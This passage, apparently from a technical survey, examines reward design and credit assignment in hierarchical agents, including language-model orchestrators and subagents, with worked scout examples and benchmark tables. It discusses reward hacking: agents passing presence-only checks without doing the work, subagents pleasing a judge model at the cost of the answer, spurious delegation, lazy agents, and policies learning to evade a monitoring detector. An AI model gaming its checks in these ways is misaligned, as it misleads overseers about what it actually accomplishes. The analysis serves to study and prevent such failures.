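A more cautious agent can still avoid this. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously, such as choosing the action with the best worst case. The worst case is −3 for standing and 6 for watching, so scouts that plan this way watch as long as they consider both readings possible. But caution can also keep the scouts from watching at all. If they also consider a third reading, in which watching gives away their position and lowers the team's reward by 20, the worst case for watching falls to −14 and the safest choice is to stay at the base.

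Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report results suggesting that the method can reduce side effects and reward hacking. To interpret its commander's orders, a subordinate would need to know which other orders the commander could have given, how subordinates would have behaved under them, and the situations in which the commander learned to use them. It would also need a list of possible objectives that included the right one. A scout that sees only its own position and order has none of this information. An untrained commander chooses orders more or less at random, so its orders are not evidence of its intent.

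### Paying for watching

Watching lowers a scout's reward by 0.5, so the commander could also offer a bonus slightly above 0.5 for watching. Two such bonuses total about 1 and raise $G$ from −3 to 6.

Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, ask how a *principal* (the commander here) should allocate a limited budget of bonuses to an agent that maximises the sum of its own reward and the bonuses. If the environment is deterministic, the principal can get the agent to adopt a plan whenever the budget covers what the agent would lose by adopting it. In one of their examples, the agent's favourite route is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the principal. The principal's favourite route is worth 6 to the agent and 5 to the principal, so the agent would need a bonus of 2 to take it. With a budget of 1, the best the principal can do is get the agent to take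 a third route, worth 7 to the agent and 3.5 to the principal.

Finding the best bonuses is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Ben-Porat and colleagues give efficient approximations for tree-shaped environments and for deterministic ones with a fixed number of steps. The principal has to know the agent's own reward and how the environment responds to each action. It also has to see the action, because the bonus depends on it, so a commander that can tell only whether the agent is present can't offer a bonus for watching.

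When the action is hidden, the principal can pay for results instead. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024), the principal offers a *contract* in each state, which lists a payment for every outcome it can observe. Payments can't be negative. Suppose the commander cannot see whether a scout watches but can later check whether its report was correct. The smallest payment that makes watching worthwhile depends on how often a scout could write a correct report without watching:

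| Correct reports if the scout watches | Correct reports if it only stands there | Payment per correct report | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 30% | 1 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 70% | 5 | 4.00 |
| 80% | 80% | no payment works | – |

In the first row, watching gives the scout $0.8 \times 1 - 0.5 = 0.3$, exactly what it would get by guessing, so the commander has to offer a slightly larger reward. The average reward is then at least 0.8, though 0.5 would offset the scout's effort. The commander has to give the excess because it can't see whether the scout watched. In the second row, the excess is much larger because a correct report is such weak evidence of watching.

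Ivanov and colleagues find good contracts by alternately improving the principal's and the agent's policies. If both improvements are exact and a task has $T$ steps, the method reaches an equilibrium in at most $T+1$ rounds. In tests on small random decision trees, the learned contracts gave the principal a result within 1–2% of the best possible.

They also tested two agents that collect coins on a grid. An agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so the pair does best if each leaves the other's coins alone. With the learned payments, the agents did about as well as fully cooperative ones, and the payments came to just over 30% of their total reward. A simpler scheme that paid out the same share of the total in every state did much worse. But the principal in this test sees what both agents do, so the test isn't evidence that contracts work when several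 agents' actions are hidden.

To calculate the payments, the principal also needs the agent's estimates of what each action is worth. A designer who trains the subordinates has these estimates and can provide them to a commander during centralised training. A commander that directs someone else's agents usually doesn't have them. But contracts are more useful to that commander, because a designer who controls the training can change the reward directly and doesn't need to keep it small.

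Contracts can align a subordinate with its commander, but they cannot make the commander's objective match the mission. If that objective counts only presence, the commander has no incentive to reward watching.

### Changing the orders along the way

A commander can also correct a proxy before the work it neglects declines too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a series of incomplete objectives can lead to steady improvement if each one includes the attributes that add the most value at that moment for the resources they use.

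Suppose the patrol robot scores 6 on two of its duties and 2 on the other two. Under the limit on the sum of squares, a small improvement on a duty uses resources in proportion to its current score. The same improvement therefore takes a third of the resources on the neglected duties, so the next order should name those two. Once they have caught up, the commander changes the order again.

The guarantee holds only if the agent does not waste resources or change the world much between orders. If the agent might do arbitrary damage for a tiny gain in its reward, the safest policy in the model is to switch it off at once. The commander also needs to see whether the agent is doing all its duties, including those that the current order leaves out. The scouts' commander could order them to watch when it noticed that they weren't watching, but a commander that receives only position reports will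 not notice.

### Checking the trained subordinates

A designer can also freeze the trained scouts, run some missions and measure $G$. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe setting, then validating the policy before deploying it. For the scouts, a single mission would be enough to show that $G$ is −3 instead of 6.

The check is reliable only if it measures $G$ accurately. If the test program counts only whether scouts are present at the sites, they will pass with a score of 7 even if they aren't watching. The designer could test whether they watch by staging events at the sites and seeing whether the scouts report them. The tests also have to cover the situations where the failure occurs. If scouts stop watching in one mission out of 100, a designer needs about 300 random test missions for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once.

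For cases where nobody can measure the true objective, Pan and colleagues tried comparing each new policy with a trusted one that people had already found acceptable. Their detectors measured how much the two policies' action probabilities differed. The table shows how often a detector gave a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Proxy | Average difference (Jensen–Shannon) | Range of differences (Hellinger) |
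|---|---|---|
| Traffic: speed only near the merge | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Traffic: speed instead of journey time | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Epidemic: political cost left out | 45.2% | 88.1% |

No detector worked well on all the tasks, and the test sets were small, with 10 to 23 policies each. A more basic problem with the approach is that a policy better than the trusted one also behaves differently from it. If the trusted scouts only stood at their sites, the detector would flag scouts that had learned to watch.

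Pan and colleagues suggest that designers could add a good detector to the training objective to discourage bad behaviour before it develops. They warn that the detector would then have to withstand a policy that is learning to evade it. If the scouts are trained to keep the detector's warning score low, that score becomes another proxy, and they may find a way to lower it without keeping watch.

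## Language-model orchestrators and their subagents

In most of the hierarchies described so far, the designer could list the possible orders and attach a reward to each one. Large language models are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and can follow written instructions. When the commander and its subordinates are language models, the designer cannot list the possible orders, because the commander can give any order that can be written.

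Papers usually call such a commander an *orchestrator* and its subordinates *subagents*. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for these systems, defines the orchestrator as the agent that splits up a task, creates subagents while it works and combines their results. It gives each subagent a role, a set of tools and a prompt. In Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a subagent works from its own instructions and tool results and sends back a single message. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the orchestrator created 32 subagents, one for each file, to analyse 24 hours of gameplay video.

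During training, the final answer is usually the only output that can be checked for correctness. The subtasks have no reference answers because the orchestrator creates them during the task.

Many of these systems learn with *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

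$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_K)}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage $\hat A_i$ more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The group's average replaces a learned critic, as *Mosaic* (2026) explains.

### A correct search and a wrong answer

Suppose the two scouts are now subagents that search written records, and the orchestrator must find the total number of trucks at sites A and B. There are 3 at A and 4 at B, so the correct answer is 7. The orchestrator assigns each scout one site's records and adds up their counts. It makes four attempts.

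| Attempt | Scout 1's count for A | Scout 2's count for B | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 7, correct |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 8, wrong |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 8, wrong |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 5, wrong |

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others each have an advantage of −0.58. In attempt 2, scout 1 did its part correctly, but the final answer was wrong. What scout 1 learns from that attempt depends on the reward design. The table applies GRPO's scaling to all three designs.

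| Reward design | Orchestrator | Scout 1 (correct) | Scout 2 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for everyone | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Separate scores | −0.58 | +0.25 | −1.16 |
| Frozen subagents | −0.58 | learns nothing | learns nothing |

### The same score for everyone

The first row is the design that Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, call MATPO. One language model plays both the planner and the workers, with a different prompt for each role. The reward for a complete attempt is

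$$R = 0.9 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.1 \times \text{format},$$

where the format score measures how many tool calls were valid, half for the planner and half for the workers. The algorithm computes the planner's advantage and copies it to every worker in the same attempt.

This design discourages scout 1's correct search in attempts 2 and 3 but encourages the same search in attempt 1. Across the group, scout 1's correct counts have an average advantage of 0.19, and its wrong count has an advantage of −0.58. The training signal is therefore right on average but noisy, as with any team reward.

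A single agent's working memory fills up with long, often irrelevant search results, a problem Mo and colleagues wanted to avoid. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions that need several facts, then tested it on three other question sets.

| Test | One agent trained with GRPO | MATPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA-text | 32.16% | 42.60% |
| WebWalkerQA | 30.14% | 33.00% |
| FRAMES | 56.22% | 63.64% |

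The average relative improvement is 18.38%. GAIA-text has only 103 questions, so the largest gain is about 11 questions. The comparison supports using a planner and workers, but it doesn't show that copying the advantage is a good way to assign credit, because Mo and colleagues did not compare it with any other method.

The paper's ablations, which removed parts of the system one at a time, concern communication instead. Performance fell when workers no longer ended with a summary of their findings, and improved when each worker's prompt repeated the user's original question. The size of that improvement is unclear because the paper's description of the comparison refers to a curve that the legend labels as a single agent. Still, the result is some evidence against complete information hiding, in which a subordinate knows nothing of its commander's larger task. A scout that knows the final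 question is about trucks can report them even if its order only mentions "vehicles".

### Separate scores for the two levels

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, train the orchestrator and the subagent as separate models. Their method, M-GRPO, gives the orchestrator 0.1 for a valid format and 0.9 for a correct answer. A subagent's reward is

$$R_S = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.4\,r_{\text{main}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{expert}},$$

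where $r_{\text{main}}$ is the orchestrator's score for correctness and $r_{\text{expert}}$ is another language model's judgement of how well the subagent carried out its subtask. Either agent gets 0 if its output has an invalid format.

If the judge gives 1 for a correct count and 0 for a wrong one, scout 1 earns 0.6 in attempt 2 and scout 2 earns 0.1. M-GRPO compares these rewards with the average for all subagents across the four attempts, about 0.51, so it makes scout 1's search more likely and scout 2's less likely.

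Even with the separate score, a correct subagent can get a negative advantage. Suppose both scouts had been right in three of the four attempts, and only scout 2 had been wrong in the fourth. The average subagent reward would be about 0.84, so scout 1's 0.6 in the failed attempt would be below average. Its advantage would be −0.77, compared with −2.39 for scout 2. A subagent with a difficult subtask can also get a negative advantage, because the average includes subagents with easier ones.

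The judge's score is an order-following reward. If the orchestrator asks for last month's trucks by mistake and scout 2 counts them correctly, scout 2 can still earn 0.6. The 0.4 for the final answer is meant to keep the subagent's work useful. But if the judge's score also runs from 0 to 1, a report that gets full marks from the judge but is useless for the answer earns 0.6, while a useful report that the judge scores at 0 earns only 0.4. When the two rewards conflict completely, the subagent therefore learns to satisfy the judge.

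Hong and colleagues call the balance between 0.4 and 0.5 crucial. Too much weight on the final answer penalises subagents for failures elsewhere, while too much on the judge may lead them to raise their scores without improving the answer. This reasoning is sensible, but the paper's ablations don't test it because they keep these weights fixed.

The ablations compare training both agents, training only the orchestrator, and training a single agent that has the subagent's tools. Rewards were highest when both agents were trained and lowest for the single agent. Training both also beat training only the orchestrator throughout the second stage on all three benchmarks, with results averaged over three test runs. The paper presents these results as learning curves. The two-agent system used 64 GPUs and the single agent used 32, so they did not have equal computing resources.

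In another ablation, training worked better when every attempt contributed the same number of subagent records. An orchestrator may call its subagent twice in one attempt and nine times in the next. M-GRPO keeps eight records per attempt, copying some at random when there are too few and dropping some when there are too many.

*Cognitive Kernel-Pro* (2025) also combines local and overall feedback, but uses both to train the main agent. It normalises subgoal and whole-task scores separately before combining them, much as the MicroRTS executor did with its reward streams.

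### Frozen subagents and temporary rewards

The Kimi Team trains only the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5, so it doesn't have to decide what each subagent should learn. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the orchestrator treats their reports as part of its environment. *Kimi K2.5* justifies this choice on the grounds that a final answer is weak evidence of how well each subagent did, and that training both levels together can be unstable.

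Freezing the scouts assigns blame correctly when the orchestrator causes the failure. If the scouts correctly report 3 and 4 and the orchestrator adds them up to 8, only the orchestrator learns from the mistake, whereas MATPO would make both correct searches less likely.

If a subagent causes the failure, the orchestrator can only learn to work around it. Suppose each scout's count is right 80% of the time, so both counts are right in 64% of attempts. An orchestrator that sends three scouts to each site and takes the majority gets both counts right about 80% of the time. Training the scouts until each is right 90% of the time would get both counts right about as often, with two searches instead of six. The workaround also depends on the scouts making independent mistakes, which is doubtful if they are all copies of one model.

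An orchestrator can also avoid subagents altogether. The Kimi Team calls this *serial collapse*, a local optimum in which the orchestrator does all the work itself. To prevent it, they train the orchestrator on

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first term rewards creating subagents, the second rewards finishing a high share of subtasks, and the third measures the quality of the final result. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ fall to zero during training.

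A temporary reward for delegating can help an orchestrator learn to delegate. Suppose it answers 50% of questions correctly alone and 40% when it first tries to delegate, but could reach 70% with practice. It would normally learn to work alone, because that earns more at first. A bonus of 0.2 for delegating raises the average reward for delegation from 0.4 to 0.6, above the 0.5 for working alone, so the orchestrator gets the practice. Once it reaches 70%, delegation remains the better choice without the bonus.

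The bonus also lets the orchestrator earn 0.7 by answering alone and creating a subagent with nothing useful to do. The Kimi Team calls this *spurious parallelism* and uses the finish reward to discourage it. That works if the pointless subtasks stay unfinished, but the orchestrator could also assign trivial ones that any subagent can finish. Removing the bonuses protects against this better, because the orchestrator is then rewarded only for the final result.

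A limit on running time gives the orchestrator another reason to divide the work well. Instead of counting every step, the Kimi Team counts the longest branch at each stage:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big).$$

If the orchestrator takes one step and its two subagents take 30 and 10, the stage counts as 31 critical steps. If the subagents take 20 each, it counts as 21, although the total work is the same. An extra subagent with a short, pointless task doesn't lengthen the longest branch, so the limit doesn't reward adding it but may not penalise it either. Many of the training tasks are also too large for one agent to finish within its step limit, which makes working alone less attractive from the start.

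| Test | One Kimi K2.5 agent | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, which involves collecting many separate facts, the system with subagents also reached the same scores 3 to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, which tests difficult web research, a single agent scored 74.9 if it discarded its history whenever its memory filled up, so about four-fifths of the gain there was possible without subagents. The subagents also had large step budgets, up to 100 steps each on BrowseComp.

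These scores compare complete systems, so they do not show how much the freezing or the temporary rewards contributed. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls Kimi K2.5 the only public industrial system in its collection whose developer explicitly discloses training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Moonshot raised the limit from 100 subagents to 300 in K2.6, according to the same survey.

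Hong and colleagues' ablation is the more direct evidence on freezing, and it favours training both levels. This fits the earlier argument that a commander can only make the best of what its frozen subordinates do. But their system had one subagent model, and the instability that worries the Kimi Team may be worse with a hundred subagents. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) also keeps the subagents frozen in its main experiments, and it rewards the supervisor for the process as well as the final answer.

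The opposite arrangement is to freeze the main model and train the subagent. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes search subagents that receive a reward of 1 if a frozen model answers correctly using the documents they found, and 0 otherwise. This teaches a subagent to find documents the main model can use. But if the main model has the right documents and still answers incorrectly, for example because it makes an arithmetic error, the subagent gets 0 for a good search.

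### Lazy language-model agents

Serial collapse leaves subagents idle because the orchestrator never calls them. Subordinates can also become idle while still taking their turns. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this in ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and another carries out the reasoning. The two agents alternate, share one set of weights, and receive the same reward for the final answer. Both see the whole conversation, so the subordinate sees much more than a search subagent does.

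During ReMA's training, the reasoning agent began to leave its turns blank or repeat what the planner had written. To measure each agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues made the model ignore one turn and recorded how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent's then fell almost to zero and the planner did nearly everything. The score on the MATH500 test fell from 75.0 to 74.4. Instructions against trivial replies raised the score to 75.6 but did not restore the reasoning agent's original influence.

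Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the training formula, which divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns $T$. If two correct attempts both have an advantage of 1.73, each turn has a weight of 0.87 in a two-turn attempt but 0.43 in a four-turn attempt, so training reinforces the turns of the shorter attempt more strongly. Attempts with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training.

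The explanation is incomplete. The paper claims that the formula also favours short attempts when both fail, but its inequality implies the reverse. With an advantage of −0.58, each turn counts for −0.29 in the short attempt and −0.14 in the long one. If short and long attempts succeed equally often, the larger per-turn rewards and penalties for short attempts cancel on average. If one kind already succeeds more often, dividing by $T$ exaggerates the difference.

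Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and gives each turn the advantage

$$A^{\text{step}} = \tilde A + \alpha\,\tilde C + \beta\,\tilde R.$$

$\tilde A$ comes from the final answer. $\tilde C$ measures the turn's influence on the next one, averaged over turns that express a similar idea. $\tilde R$ applies when the reasoning agent discards its earlier work and starts again. It is positive if restarting raised the model's confidence in a correct final answer or lowered its confidence in a wrong one.

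| Average over seven mathematics tests | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, prompted but not trained | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| ReMA | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| One agent trained with GRPO | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Dr. MAMR | 58.43 | 62.49 |

ReMA did worse than a single agent at both sizes, while Dr. MAMR did better. With the smaller model, ReMA's training reward also collapsed to zero after 150 steps, and Dr. MAMR's training remained stable. Removing each part of the method in turn gave these results:

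| Version, 7-billion-parameter model | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 |
| With the division by turns | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 |
| Without the influence reward | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 |
| Without the restart reward | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 |

Every part helped on every test, so the ablation supports removing the division more strongly than the theorem does. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so its drop from 20.00 to 13.33 is a difference of two answers, but the seven-point drop on OlympiadBench without the influence reward is harder to dismiss.

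Influence is still a proxy for usefulness, because a reasoning agent that confidently gives the planner a wrong number has a large influence on the next turn. The reward for the final answer discourages this, but the same noisy signal failed to prevent laziness in ReMA.

### Asking what another attempt would have done

According to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), training these systems requires dividing credit among agents as well as over time. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) proposes Shapley-based credit for a planner and workers that share one model.

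Plain Shapley shares help scout 1 only partly. If neither count is worth anything without the other, both scouts get a share of 0 in attempt 2, so scout 1 no longer gets the blame, but scout 2 doesn't get it either.

A counterfactual like COMA's can tell them apart. Suppose the trainer keeps scout 1's correct count and reruns scout 2 several times. Scout 2 was right in two of the four attempts, so the final answer would be correct about half of the time. Scout 2's actual result was 0, so its credit is $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$. If the trainer instead keeps scout 2's wrong count and reruns scout 1, the answer stays wrong, so scout 1's credit is 0. The drawback is that every rerun may be a long search with dozens of tool calls.

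### Earlier findings that remain untested

In the smaller hierarchies, a team reward became harder to learn from as the team grew. Language-model systems should have the same problem. Suppose a task needs 100 subagents, each of which is right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the answer. The final answer is correct only about 37% of the time. A shared score penalizes all 100 subagents for a failed attempt, even though more than 98 of them, on average, did their work correctly. Neither MATPO nor Kimi K2.5 tests this prediction, because MATPO's experiments used one planner role and one worker role, and Kimi K2.5's many subagents do not learn.

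The advantage of training subordinates before their commander may carry over more easily to language models. They can follow many orders before this training begins, so the orchestrator starts with fairly competent subagents. The Kimi Team first trains its orchestrator with small subagents and later switches to larger ones for efficiency. The switch changes how useful each order is, and an orchestrator that learned to avoid giving difficult orders to small subagents might be slow to try them with larger ones.

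Strictly local rewards have had little testing on language-model subagents. M-GRPO's format score is local, and its judge's score could be too if it were based only on the subagent's instructions and work. Removing the 0.4 for the final answer from the subagents' reward would come close to Dayan and Hinton's original reward hiding. Comparing subagents trained with and without it would show whether they need to learn from the overall result at all.

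It is also unclear how much subagents respond to the details of their orders. A subagent that sees the user's original question might search for the same things whatever the orchestrator asks. Paired tests like those in MicroRTS could measure this by giving a subagent two different orders for the same question and comparing the resulting searches. The published ablations of MATPO and M-GRPO do not include such a test.

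Workers can also influence the planner. Mo and colleagues saw cases where the planner noticed a problem in a worker's report, then dropped its objection and followed the wrong lead. They suspect this happened because the system presented workers' reports to the planner as user messages, which language models learn to comply with. The worry in the earlier hierarchies was instead that subordinates would not obey their commander.
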